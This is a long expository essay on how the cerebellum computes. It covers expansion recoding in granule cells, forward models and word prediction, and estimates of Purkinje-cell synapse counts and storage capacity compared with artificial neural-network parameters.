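Suppose the cerebellum should brace the wrist when the hand pushes something heavy or pulls something light, but not when it pushes something light or pulls something heavy. Four mossy fibres carry the signals "push", "pull", "heavy" and "light". If the Purkinje cell received these signals directly, gave each a weight and added them, push + heavy and pull + light would both have to exceed some threshold, and push + light and pull + heavy would both have to fall below it. But the two pairs of sums have the same total, because each pair uses all four weights once. Two numbers above a threshold cannot have the same total as two numbers below it, so no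 set of weights will work.

We now add six granule cells, one for each pair of fibres. Each cell fires only if both of its inputs are active. The table leaves out two of them (push + pull and heavy + light) because they never fire. The other four respond, in order, to push + heavy, pull + light, push + light and pull + heavy. Their weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Situation | x (push, pull, heavy, light) | Totals, Ax | Firing, g(Ax) | Output, y |
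|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push something heavy | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Pull something light | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Push something light | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Pull something heavy | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The task that was impossible is now easy, because pushing something heavy and pushing something light activate different granule cells, even though they share half of their mossy-fibre signals.

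Learning also becomes easier. Suppose every weight starts at zero and the learning rate is one half. The first time the hand pushes something heavy, the output is 0 instead of 1, so the weight of the first granule cell rises to 0.5. It rises to 0.75 the next time and keeps approaching 1. No other weight changes, so the Purkinje cell keeps what it has learned about light objects. If it received input directly from the mossy fibres, the same training would raise the weight of "push" and make the cell more likely to respond wrongly to a light object.

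*Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, a modelling paper, describes expansion recoding, in which signals go to a larger population of cells and a smaller fraction of cells fires at any moment than in the input population. This makes two similar inputs less alike. According to *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, researchers widely agree that the granule cells do this.

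### Why it takes so many cells

Expansion requires many neurons because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. A hundred mossy fibres can form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four. No brain could have a granule cell for every combination it might need, so the theory assumes a very large random sample of them, enough that any two situations worth distinguishing will activate somewhat different cells.

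The number of inputs to a Purkinje cell also limits how much it can learn. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover showed that a unit that takes a weighted sum of N inputs can learn to sort at most about 2N random patterns into two groups. A Purkinje cell could therefore learn about 2,000 patterns if it received input directly from 1,000 mossy fibres, and about 200,000 if it received input from 100,000 granule cells whose signals were independent.

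Each of those granule cells can be very simple, because it only has to detect one small combination. Four inputs and a threshold are enough for that, and the cell can stay silent most of the time. More inputs per cell would be worse, because cells that each sampled most of the available fibres would all respond to much the same things. So if the theory is right, the cerebellum has tens of billions of granule cells because its method of learning needs many small detectors, and one granule cell contributes far less than one neuron in the cortex.

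Much smaller brains use the same layout. In *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*, Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2022) traced the wiring of a mouse's cerebellum. Their preprint notes that part of the fly's brain, and a lobe that electric fish use to sense electric fields, also spread signals over many cells before bringing them together again. Spreading signals this way seems to have evolved because it helps with learning in general, whether or not the learning involves thought.

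### Is the wiring random?

Marr and Albus assumed that granule cells take their inputs at random from the mossy fibres within reach, which makes their signals as varied as possible. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues cut a small block of tissue from lobule V, near the midline, into 1,176 slices about 45 millionths of a millimetre thick. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope and used artificial neural networks to follow each cell from slice to slice. They reconstructed more than 5,500 neurons and analysed more than 150,000 synapses.

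The basic layout was as Marr and Albus had supposed. Granule cells had 4.4 dendrites on average, and each dendrite connected to a single mossy-fibre ending. There were only about three granule cells for every mossy-fibre ending, so the expansion was smaller, at least locally, than in the textbook account.

But the wiring was not random. Pairs of granule cells shared two or more inputs more often than chance would produce, and the best-connected third of mossy-fibre endings reached four times as many granule cells as the worst-connected third. At the next stage, parallel fibres formed synapses with only about half of the Purkinje cells they touched, although many models had assumed that they formed synapses with all of them. *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells as a substrate*, a 2026 paper, notes that the classic theories do not account for these partial connections.

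Nguyen and colleagues used simulations to look for an advantage in this redundancy. Random wiring lets the granule layer represent the most patterns, but noise in a few fibres can then make one pattern look like another. Compared with random wiring, the traced wiring separated similar inputs better and very different inputs somewhat less well. That trade-off suits a system that has to make fine corrections. The traced wiring also made signals from the less well-connected fibres harder to distinguish.

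In one simulation, when Purkinje cells received input from only half of the granule cells, the number of independent signals available to them fell by about 5 per cent. This is partly because, in the most densely traced part of the block, about 2,400 granule cells received input from fewer than 800 mossy-fibre endings, so many of their signals were bound to overlap. Even so, the human cerebellum's 69 billion neurons probably provide far fewer than 69 billion independent signals.

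Lobule V is mainly a motor area. In *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026) found the opposite pattern in Crus I of a mouse, where granule cells shared fewer inputs than chance predicts. If that holds up, the part of the cerebellum most involved in cognition may be wired to give granule cells varied inputs rather than redundant ones. But they could use only the 53 granule cells whose inputs all lay inside the block of tissue. Their simulations also seem to draw only on the 166 mossy-fibre endings that those cells contact. Each of these endings contacts at least one of the real cells, whereas a random simulation will leave some endings unused and assign too many cells to others, which by itself would make simulated cells share more inputs. A larger block of tissue would settle whether granule cells in Crus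 I do share fewer inputs than chance predicts.

These findings are consistent with the formula, because A can be any sparse table. But the mouse data count against the assumption that the table is random, unshaped by evolution or by learning early in life.

### Predicting where the hand will be

The formula describes how the circuit could learn, but what it learns depends on the signals in x and the errors the climbing fibres carry. For movement, the leading hypothesis is that the cerebellum learns forward models, which predict what will happen next given the current state and a command.

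The brain needs such predictions because its information about the body is always late. A signal about the hand's position takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach the brain and affect the movement. In that time, a hand travelling at one metre a second moves ten centimetres. If the brain waited for the signal, it would correct errors that no longer existed and miss new ones. The hand would overshoot and swing back, much as it did in Gordon Holmes's wounded soldiers.

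A forward model lets the brain guide a movement without waiting for sensory feedback. The mossy fibres carry the arm's latest known position and a copy of the command, and the cerebellum uses these to estimate where the hand should be now. When the sensory signal arrives a moment later, any difference between it and the estimate is the error that the climbing fibres need to improve the model. Sensory feedback thus repeatedly provides the correct answer, so the model can learn without a teacher.

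In 2008 Ito proposed that the same thing happens in thought. On his account, the prefrontal cortex manipulates ideas and images held elsewhere in the neocortex, much as the motor cortex manipulates an arm. With practice the cerebellum could learn a model of how those ideas behave, and familiar lines of thought could then run quickly and without conscious effort. The argument depends on the cerebellum's circuit being uniform. If lobule V and Crus II have the same circuitry, they may well perform the same computation on different inputs.

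For language, the parallel would look like this:

| | Reaching for a cup | Following a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Position and speed of the arm | The words so far |
| New event | A motor command | The latest word |
| Prediction | Where the hand will be | What word comes next |
| Error | The hand is somewhere else | A different word arrives |

The parallel between movements and words is imperfect, but it leads to an experiment. A listener issues no command, and the laws of physics allow an arm far fewer possible movements than a speaker has words to choose from.

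### Sunscreen in Crus II

If the right cerebellum predicts words, its activity should depend on how predictable the next word is. This is hard to test, because predictable sentences are also easier to read and usually contain different words than unpredictable ones. Lesage, Hansen and Miall (2017) avoided most of these problems in *Right Lateral Cerebellum Represents Linguistic Predictability*.

They scanned 18 people with fMRI and excluded one because the signal from the outer cerebellum was too weak. Each trial began with a sentence that set the scene, such as one about Sonja wanting to avoid sunburn. After a pause, a second sentence followed without its last word, such as "She had brought some". The last word appeared a few seconds later, and people pressed a button to indicate whether it was a likely ending.

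Lesage and colleagues had already asked 43 other people to complete the sentences. If 95 per cent of them chose "sunscreen", the ending was highly predictable. The researchers built other items from similar fragments, but with a first sentence that left the ending open. The two kinds of item therefore used almost the same words and differed only in what people could expect.

The pauses also varied in length from trial to trial, so the researchers could separate activity during the unfinished sentence from activity during the last word. The earlier activity could not come from the button press or from surprise at the ending. The researchers also recorded heartbeat and breathing and removed their effects, an important precaution in this part of the brain.

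Only one area of the cerebellum, in right Crus II, became more active as a sentence's ending became more predictable. The same area responded more to an unlikely last word than to a likely one, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.037). A forward model for sentences would produce both results, the first when it makes a prediction and the second when the prediction fails.

The results have other possible explanations. Five areas outside the cerebellum, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area, also became more active when the last word was more predictable. Since fMRI mostly measures the cerebellum's input, Crus II could have been receiving a copy of a prediction made in the cortex. Silent repetition could also explain the activity. A forward model in movement predicts a fraction of a second ahead, but here people waited between 3 and 7.5 seconds for the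 last word. That gave them time to repeat a word such as "sunscreen" silently, which they could do only if a particular word had come to mind.

Lesage and colleagues also asked the same people to judge whether successive words rhymed, whether pictures belonged to the same category and whether unfamiliar written shapes matched. The Crus II area responded significantly only in the rhyming task. This gives some support to the second possibility, that the area may handle the sounds of expected words rather than their meanings, but the differences between the three tasks were too small to be sure. LeBel and colleagues' work with spoken stories instead suggests a role in processing meaning.

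The earlier stimulation experiment with the boat is still the better evidence that the cerebellum contributes to prediction. In that experiment, disturbing the right cerebellum delayed people's predictions.

### A model cerebellum that reads novels

A computer model can show whether a circuit like the cerebellum's could learn to predict words at all. In *Emergence of syntax and word prediction in an artificial neural circuit*, Ohmae and Ohmae (2024) built one with three layers, representing granule cells, Purkinje cells and the neurons of the deep nuclei.

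Each of 3,000 simulated granule cells stood for one common English word, so the input contained nothing about meaning or grammar. When a word arrived, its cell sent a signal to 192 Purkinje cells, which sent signals to 3,000 output cells, one for each word that might come next. When the real next word arrived, simulated climbing fibres carried the error back to adjust the weights.

A circuit in which signals only move forward could base its predictions only on the latest word. But the deep nuclei send some fibres back to the granule layer, a connection that classic models leave out. Ohmae and Ohmae included this connection in their model, so each new word reached the Purkinje cells together with some information about the words before it.

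The researchers trained the model on eight passes through about 79,000 sentences from novels such as *Moby-Dick* and other texts. On new, fairly simple sentences, its top five guesses included the right word 38 per cent of the time, up from about 17 per cent early in training, when it simply favoured the most common words. For nouns that followed a verb, its top five guesses included the right word 23 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent when the researchers blocked the return path.

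A separate classifier could use the activity of the model's Purkinje cells to tell whether a word belonged to the subject, the verb or the object of a sentence with about 96 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent. It could even distinguish "the" in a subject from "the" in an object. Nobody had given the model any information about grammar. It learned this because knowing the current part of a sentence helps to predict what comes next.

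So a circuit with this general plan can learn some word prediction and a little syntax. It needs only a little because the subject comes first in simple English sentences, so the circuit can identify it largely from a trace of whether a verb has already appeared. The result doesn't depend on anything special to the cerebellum. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman showed that a small generic network with a return path also learns grammatical categories when trained to predict the next word.

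The model also omits the cerebellum's most distinctive feature, the expansion of inputs onto a much larger number of granule cells, which helps separate inputs that overlap. In the model, every word has its own granule cell from the start, so no inputs overlap. It has 16 granule cells per Purkinje cell, where a human has thousands. Its layer sizes imply only about 1.2 million adjustable weights, so it offers little guidance on what tens of billions of granule cells would add, though it does show that the learning rule and the loop are enough to get started without them.

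### One computation or several?

Marr's formula, Ito's mental models and the model of Ohmae and Ohmae all suggest that the cerebellum performs the same computation everywhere, and that its functions differ because its inputs differ. The main argument for this is that it would be odd if the same circuit had evolved throughout the cerebellar cortex but was used in unrelated ways. If the idea is right, the findings from decades of research on eye and arm movements also explain what Crus II computes.

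In a 2019 article in *Neuron*, Jörn Diedrichsen, Maedbh King, Richard Ivry and colleagues questioned this, asking whether the cerebellum has a "universal transform" or "multiple functionality". They pointed to the great variety of tasks that activate it and of cortical areas it is connected to, and suggested that the same circuit might serve different functions in different places. Similarly, the same electronic amplifier can boost a signal, compare two voltages or keep time, depending on how an engineer connects it.

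"Prediction" is also such a broad term that it may explain nothing, since almost any learned response can be described as a prediction of something. To make the claim specific for language, we would need to know what the climbing fibres in Crus II signal. If they fire when an unexpected word arrives, that would support the forward-model account. If they instead fire when a listener loses track of the conversation, or for some reason nobody has thought of, the circuit is learning something else. fMRI cannot settle this because it does not separate climbing-fibre signals from other activity.

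The two sides are partly describing the cerebellum at different levels. The cerebellum may well compute y = w · g(Ax) everywhere, but the formula doesn't limit what y can represent. Ohmae and Ohmae report that Diedrichsen, Ivry and colleagues themselves called for a more abstract account, based on the activity of whole networks. Ohmae and Ohmae offer their model as such an account because one circuit in it learned both prediction and syntax. But these two abilities are not independent, because a network can hardly get good at predicting words without learning some grammar. The case for a single computation would be stronger if one circuit learned two unrelated tasks.

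### The cerebellum as a small language model

In *The brain versus AI* (2024), Ohmae and Ohmae went further and argued that the cerebellum, the neocortex and large AI models all work in basically the same way. In their account, each learns to predict what will happen next, corrects itself using its errors, and so builds a model of the world that it can use to predict, to understand what it perceives and to generate speech or action. Their main example is large language models, which learn to predict the next word but can also write and answer questions.

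Ohmae and Ohmae (2025), in *The brain-AI convergence*, also describe how the cerebellum differs from the neocortex and from Transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier words that matter for the present one, however far back they are. Ohmae and Ohmae think the neocortex does something similar at each stage of processing. In their account, the cerebellum is a simple three-layer network with a return path and no attention. It relies mostly on recent input and supports the neocortex by being large and fast.

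They suspect that its support matters most in childhood. The cerebellum could learn roughly where subjects and objects fall in a sentence before the neocortex does, and pass this on until the neocortex could work without its help. This would explain why adults lose so little language after cerebellar damage. But the evidence that children lose more is confounded by differences in their tumours and treatment, and the woman born without a cerebellum did learn to talk.

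*Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 version of the argument, goes further and describes the right lateral cerebellum as essential for next-word prediction and grammar. But the lawyer who lost most of his right cerebellum still understood language normally, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Or does it make up for slow nerves?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the cerebellum a more modest role. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an estimate of the computing power human-level AI would need, he calls the whole cerebellum "a massive workaround" for slow signals between neurons.

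In Byrnes's account, the cerebellum monitors signals all over the nervous system, learns which circumstances precede each one, and sends the same signal itself a fraction of a second early. If the cortex is about to produce some output after several steps of processing, the cerebellum can produce it sooner, though it occasionally makes a mistake. The real signal then arrives and serves as the correction. Byrnes takes the circuit and the learning rule from Marr, Albus and Ito, and adds the claim that their purpose is to save time.

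For movement, this is close to the standard view. In 1993, Chris Miall (later one of Lesage's co-authors) and colleagues compared the cerebellum to a Smith predictor, a device engineers use to control machines whose feedback arrives late. Byrnes extends the idea to everything the cerebellum does, including its work for the cortex.

Several findings fit this account well. The woman born without a cerebellum learned to talk late, and stimulation of the cerebellum delayed listeners' predictions. Daniel and colleagues' patients were slow to reject wrong answers but about as accurate as healthy people at sums and letter problems.

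Other findings fit Byrnes's view less well. Patients in the same study were less accurate at judging an invented grammar, and a delay should not by itself make answers wrong. Schmahmann and Sherman's patients drew diagrams in a disorganised way, which seems to involve more than slowness. In Lesage and colleagues' experiment, Crus II was active during pauses of several seconds, when there was no hurry. Byrnes could reply that a system built to save time runs whether or not time is short, and that a brain whose signals arrive late will also make mistakes, as a pianist does when the sound lags behind the keys. Those replies are reasonable, but they make the view harder to test.

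### What would a faster machine need?

Nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second at best, and many are far slower. Electrical signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster, so a machine that used them would not have the problem that Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists to solve. Only Byrnes draws a conclusion about machines, but the other positions also have consequences for them.

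| If the cerebellum ... | A machine with fast signals ... |
|---|---|
| performs one computation, learned prediction, on many inputs | still needs learned prediction, but could do it in any part of the network |
| does several different things with one circuit | can drop the functions that compensate for delay and has to replace the rest |
| learns a world model, as the neocortex and large AI models do | needs no separate cerebellum, though it may need extra capacity to hold what the cerebellum learns |
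| mainly offsets slow signals | needs almost nothing in its place |

Even fast machines can benefit from shortcuts. A robot's arm takes time to move however fast its circuits are. Large language models take time to produce each word, and engineers often speed them up by having a small model predict the next few words, which the large model then checks all at once. The small model works much as Byrnes imagines the cerebellum working. It has far fewer parameters than the large model and, with suitable checking, speeds up the answer without changing its quality.

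For language in adults, the evidence fits Byrnes's view and the idea of a supporting predictor about equally well, because under both, losing the cerebellum should impair speed and fluency more than understanding. The two views differ over what the cerebellum stores. If it only anticipates what the cortex is about to do, most of what it has learned is a faster copy of what the cortex already contains. If it has learned things about language that the cortex has not, a machine would have to store them too, and the number of cerebellar synapses that can change with learning limits how much that could be.

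## How many synapses does the cerebellum have, and how many parameters is that?

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human cerebellum. Researchers have counted its cells and examined the dendrites of a few, so any total comes from multiplying the number of cells by the estimated number of synapses on each. The simplest method is to count each synapse once, at the receiving cell.

Most of the cerebellum's synapses are either mossy fibre synapses on granule cells or parallel fibre synapses on Purkinje cells. In the Marr–Albus–Ito formula, the mossy fibre synapses correspond to the entries in the wiring table A, and the parallel fibre synapses correspond to the adjustable weights w.

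The granule cells are quick to count:

69 billion granule cells × 4 inputs ≈ 0.28 trillion synapses

This counts nearly every neuron in the cerebellum as a granule cell, which is close enough. The uncertainty hardly matters, because even with the stereological estimate of 109 billion granule cells and the 4.4 dendrites per cell that Nguyen and colleagues found in mice, the total would be under half a trillion synapses. Granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain, therefore receive less than 1 per cent as many synapses as the neocortex does.

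### How many inputs does a Purkinje cell have?

Purkinje cells are few, but each has many inputs. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a collection of estimates by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a figure of "up to 200,000" per cell from a summary of textbooks. With 15 million Purkinje cells, that gives up to 3 trillion synapses. *From the perceptron to the cerebellum* (Brunel, Hakim and Nadal, 2025) uses the same number of cells but only about 100,000 inputs each, which would halve the total.

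For a long time the best-known direct estimate was Napper and Harvey's 1988 figure of 175,000 parallel-fibre synapses per Purkinje cell in rats. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, think this is at least six times too high. Most parallel-fibre synapses are on spines, which are tiny knobs on a dendrite. Napper and Harvey worked from the volume that synapses took up in the tissue, and their result implies about 17 spines per micrometre of dendrite. Most counts along rodent dendrites have found between one and seven.

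Two groups have recently looked at human Purkinje cells. Both used the same arithmetic:

spines per cell = length of dendrite × spines per unit of length

Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024), in *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, studied six Purkinje cells from two people who had died at 66 and 92. They injected fluorescent dye into single cells in thick slices of tissue from near the midline of the cerebellum, filling each cell to the tips of its branches. They then traced the branches in three dimensions and counted the spines on sample stretches. The cells averaged 20,167 micrometres of dendrite (about two centimetres), with about two spines per micrometre. The average cell had 38,000 spines and the largest had 98,000.

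Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, measured five cells and got a very different answer. They took tissue from lobules VI to VIII, away from the midline, and used an antibody that attaches to calbindin, a protein found throughout the Purkinje cell. They measured 63,645 micrometres of dendrite per cell, more than six centimetres, which would make the Purkinje cell the largest neuron yet measured in the human brain. On short stretches photographed at higher magnification, they found 6.8 spines per micrometre. That makes about 430,000 spines per cell, and they give a range of 400,000 to 600,000.

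The two studies differ more than elevenfold because dendrite length differs roughly threefold and density somewhat more. The cells came from different parts of the cerebellum, and Busch and Hansel found that cells near the midline more often have a single trunk, but this could hardly explain so large a difference. Incomplete staining is a more likely reason. In the 2024 study, the standard deviation of dendrite length was three quarters of the average, as expected if the dye had filled some cells much better than others or some branches had been cut off during slicing.

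The mouse figures in the same study also suggest an undercount. Masoli and colleagues calculated about 5,000 spines for a mouse Purkinje cell in that study, but in their 2025 review they settle on about 35,000. If the earlier work undercounted human spines by the same factor of seven, the human figure becomes about 265,000. The review gives a human average of about 360,000, nearly ten times what several of the same researchers had reported the year before. Masoli and colleagues still think it is too early to rule out lower spine densities, because so few human cells have been examined.

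### Half a million or a million?

There can be more synapses than spines, because some spines have two heads and each head can receive its own parallel fibre. Busch and Hansel also described a previously unreported structure, the "spine cluster", which has one large head with about five bulges. Clusters made up 7 to 10 per cent of the human spines, but only one of 1,380 mouse spines was a cluster. They estimate that a human Purkinje cell may receive about 750,000 inputs if every bulge has a synapse. Their abstract gives a range of 500,000 to 1 million.

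The estimate of 750,000 synapses looks a little high. Multiplying the study's own averages, with two synapses for each forked spine and one for each bulge in a cluster, gives about 590,000. Reaching 750,000 requires starting from 500,000 spines instead of 430,000 and using the higher share of clusters. The larger starting figure could still be right, because a little of each cell was missing from the tissue.

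It is unknown whether the bulges have synapses. They are between 0.2 and 0.5 micrometres across, and the microscope could not separate objects closer than about 0.24 micrometres. An electron microscope could show whether synapses are present. Old age does not fully explain the clusters, since the researchers also saw them in tissue from a man who had died at 37.

### From one cell to the whole cerebellum

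Counts of human Purkinje cells run from about 15 to 30 million. With 500,000 to 750,000 inputs each, the total is:

- low: 15 million × 500,000 = 7.5 trillion
- high: 30 million × 750,000 = 22.5 trillion

This calculation assumes that five cells from one part of the cerebellum are typical of all the others. Busch and Hansel chose well-separated, nearly complete cells, which makes sense for tracing but doesn't give a random sample. A middle estimate multiplies the 2025 review's 360,000 spines per cell by the 28 million Purkinje cells from the 2003 stereological count, giving about 10 trillion spines.

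Synapses per parallel fibre can be used to check this estimate, because a parallel fibre forms each of these synapses. Dividing 7.5 to 22.5 trillion synapses by 69 billion fibres gives about 110 to 330 synapses per fibre. According to Brunel and colleagues, a parallel fibre passes through the dendrites of a few hundred Purkinje cells and forms a synapse with about half of them. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 500, each fibre should make 100 to 250 synapses, which covers most of the estimated range. The older total of 3 trillion would mean only 43 synapses per fibre, and the 2024 study's figure of 38,000 spines per cell would mean fewer than 20.

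A different check gives a lower number than the high estimates. In their review, Masoli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 33,500 parallel fibres passing through a patch of human tissue 200 by 160 micrometres. The dendrites of Busch and Hansel's cells spread over an area about seven times as large, so about 250,000 fibres would cross them. If half of those fibres formed one synapse each, a Purkinje cell would have only about 120,000 inputs. The fibre count is very uncertain, with a standard deviation larger than its average, and a fibre sometimes makes more than one synapse on the same cell. Still, this check is a reason to keep the old figure of 3 trillion as a lower limit for now.

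These totals leave out some smaller groups of synapses. Climbing fibres make perhaps a few thousand synapses on each Purkinje cell, which adds about a tenth of a trillion at most. Parallel fibres also contact the basket, stellate and Golgi cells, and there seems to be no good count of those contacts in humans.

### Next to the neocortex

The usual synapse count for the neocortex comes from stereology. AI Impacts quotes an article in the journal *Neurology* that gives about 20 billion neocortical neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion in total. It also lists a count of 150 trillion. The cerebellum's 3 to 22.5 trillion Purkinje inputs are about 2 to 16 per cent of these totals. The cerebellum therefore probably has less than a sixth as many synapses as the neocortex, although it has four times as many neurons.

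The textbook figures for the cortex range more widely, from 60 to 240 trillion synapses. Using the extremes on both sides would widen the range of the comparison to about 1 to 38 per cent, but that pairs the least likely values with each other.

People often get a far larger number for the brain by a simple mistake:

86 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses ≈ 600 trillion

AI Impacts traced a version of this to Wikipedia, which in 2015 gave 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each and cited the *Neurology* article, although the article gave 7,000 only for neocortical neurons. At 7,000 synapses each, Azevedo and colleagues' 16.3 billion cortical neurons would have 114 trillion. Nearly all of the other 490 trillion comes from the cerebellum, where the calculation mistakenly counts 7,000 inputs per granule cell instead of four. Even on the highest count above, the cerebellum averages only about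 330 synapses per neuron.

The opposite error is to apply the whole-brain average to the neocortex. AI Impacts notes that the average neuron in the whole brain has about 1,000 synapses. That average is low because most neurons are granule cells, so it is no more suitable for the neocortex than 7,000 is for the cerebellum. Using it would give the neocortex only 16 trillion synapses, and the cerebellum's 7.5 to 22.5 trillion would be between 46 and 138 per cent of that.

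The cerebellum's synapse count is large relative to the neocortex's only if weak or redundant synapses are excluded in the neocortex but not in the cerebellum. It could be argued that only 1,000 or so of a cortical neuron's 7,000 synapses are useful, because the rest are too weak or too redundant to count. But the same test should then apply to the cerebellum, and if its count also falls sevenfold, it again has between 7 and 20 per cent as many synapses as the neocortex.

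### Does fixed wiring count?

Parameters have to be adjustable, and in the classic theory only the Purkinje weights are. On that view, the 0.28 trillion granule-cell inputs are not parameters and are closer to the network's design, which an engineer might write in a few lines of code ("connect each unit to four inputs chosen at random").

The inputs to real granule cells aren't quite random, as the mouse wiring showed, and some of these synapses may change with experience. But counting every granule-cell input as a parameter would add less than 4 per cent to the total of 7.5 trillion.

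How well the fixed wiring mixes its inputs matters more, because it affects how much each Purkinje weight adds to what the cell can compute. Suppose two parallel fibres always fire together. A Purkinje cell that gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.5 does exactly what it would do with one fibre and a weight of 0.8, so its two synapses provide only one useful parameter.

Brunel and colleagues review attempts to measure this overlap. Several groups recorded granule cells in mice and young zebrafish and found that many cells carried much the same few signals. A later team recorded parallel fibres in mice that were free to run on a wheel or move their whiskers, and estimated about one independent signal for every five fibres. They thought the earlier tasks had been too simple to bring out more variety. If that ratio holds, it would reduce the 7.5 to 22.5 trillion weights to 1.5 to 4.5 trillion useful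 ones. But a mouse on a wheel also does only a few things, so the true number may well be higher. Neurons in the neocortex share signals too, so a fair comparison would also reduce the neocortex's count.

### What about synapses that do nothing?

Many of the synapses on Purkinje cells seem to have no detectable effect. In 2002 Isope and Barbour stimulated granule cells in slices of rat cerebellum while recording from a Purkinje cell whose dendrites their parallel fibres should cross. Anatomy suggested that about half of the granule cells should have a synapse on that Purkinje cell, but only about one in ten produced a response. They concluded that around 80 per cent of the synapses were silent:

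silent share = 1 − (10% detected ÷ 50% expected) = 80%

The expected figure of half came from Harvey and Napper's study of rat anatomy. Masoli and colleagues dispute that study's high synapse counts, but the wiring that Nguyen and colleagues traced in mice also supports about half, so the expectation looks sound.

The 2025 review reopens the question of what share of synapses are silent, because researchers found that 93 per cent of Purkinje spines in mice have a synapse. But that finding doesn't show how many of the synapses work, since one can look complete under a microscope and still transmit no signal that an electrode can detect. The review still comes close to the older number, suggesting that up to 85 per cent of the spines are silent, slow or weak.

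Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004) offer an explanation for why the brain would keep so many useless contacts in *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights*. They treated the Purkinje cell as a perceptron, a simple unit that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. They then calculated what its weights would look like if it had learned as many random patterns as it could. Parallel fibres can only excite a Purkinje cell, so no weight can fall below zero. Learning pushes many weights down to zero, where they stay. At full capacity, at least half of the weights are zero, and more if the cell needs a safety margin against noise.

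The predicted spread of weights closely matched the synaptic strengths measured in rats. This doesn't prove that the cells are full of memories, because other theories also predict many silent synapses. *Silent Synapses, LTP, and the Indirect Parallel-Fibre Pathway* derives the same prediction from noise. Most of the parallel fibres reaching a Purkinje cell carry signals that have little to do with any particular task, and the best weight for such a signal is zero or close to it.

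In both theories, learning has set a silent synapse's strength to zero or left it there, so the synapse still counts as a parameter. Brunel and colleagues point out that removing the silent synapses wouldn't change what the cell does now, but would reduce its capacity to learn new things to about a fifth. There is also direct evidence that silent synapses can become active. *Remodeling of functional connectivity at granule cell–Purkinje cell synapses*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that a burst of high-frequency stimulation switched on half of the previously silent synapses in slices of mouse cerebellum.

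Whether to count silent synapses therefore depends on whether the network has to keep learning. One that learns as a person does needs all of them, but a copy of an adult cerebellum that never learned anything more could do without them, which would leave 1.5 to 4.5 trillion of the 7.5 to 22.5 trillion Purkinje inputs. Engineers can likewise delete many near-zero weights from a trained artificial network with little loss in performance. The neocortex's synapses should be counted the same way, because Brunel and colleagues cite evidence for silent synapses there too.

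### How much can one synapse store?

Counting synapses as parameters also assumes that each synapse stores about as much information as an artificial weight. The 2004 model by Brunel and colleagues gives a way to test this. They asked how many random input patterns a cell with 150,000 inputs, a figure from rats, could learn to respond to correctly by firing or staying quiet. They set the safety margin against noise by fitting the model to the measured synapses.

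The answer was about 0.26 patterns per synapse. Thomas Cover's limit, by comparison, is two patterns per input. Forbidding negative weights halves the limit, and the safety margin takes most of the rest. In the fitted model the cell should fire for 37 per cent of the patterns, and a yes-or-no answer with those odds contains about 0.95 bits of information. It would contain exactly one bit if both answers were equally common. So:

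patterns learned = 0.26 × 150,000 ≈ 39,000

information = 39,000 × 0.95 bits ≈ 37,000 bits ≈ 4.6 kilobytes

Brunel and colleagues round these to 40,000 patterns and 5 kilobytes per Purkinje cell, or about a quarter of a bit per synapse. Fifteen million of these cells could store 75 gigabytes.

That total combines human cell numbers with rat synapse numbers. If human synapses also store a quarter of a bit each, a Purkinje cell with 500,000 to 750,000 inputs could hold 16 to 23 kilobytes, and the whole cerebellum 230 to 700 gigabytes.

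These figures are probably too high for a real cerebellum, because the model assumed that the patterns were unrelated. In *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models*, Clopath, Nadal and Brunel (2012) call this assumption clearly unrealistic, since what a person senses and does at one moment closely resembles what came just before. Related patterns contain less new information. Purkinje cells may also store some of the same information as one another, because those that share a climbing-fibre input get the same corrections and will learn similar things to the extent that their other inputs are similar.

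The capacity per synapse also depends on the task. In *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses*, Ingrosso (2020) calculated a limit of 0.5 for a unit that learns graded signals instead of yes-or-no answers, whatever its mix of excitatory and inhibitory weights. A quarter of a bit is therefore only a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate.

Converting stored information into parameters also requires knowing how much information an artificial weight holds. Many language models store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with about 37 billion parameters takes up 75 gigabytes. But training does not fill all 16 bits with learned information, so the model's file size can't be compared directly with the amount of information a cell has learned.

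A fairer comparison gives an artificial perceptron the same task. By Cover's limit, it can learn at most two random yes-or-no answers per weight, or two bits, however precisely a computer stores the weight. One Purkinje synapse, at a quarter of a bit, is then equivalent to an eighth of an artificial weight. This comparison favors the artificial weight, because it assumes the weight's theoretical maximum, with no noise and with negative values allowed. Even so, the cerebellum's 7.5 to 22.5 trillion synapses would be equivalent to between 0.9 and 2.8 trillion weights.

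The table compares these ways of counting. The synapse totals are slightly higher than the Purkinje totals because they also include the granule-cell inputs.

| Way of counting | Cerebellum | Neocortex | Cerebellum relative to neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 synapses for every neuron (a mistake) | 483 trillion | 114 trillion | 420% |
| All synapses, older Purkinje figure | 3.3 trillion | 140–150 trillion | 2% |
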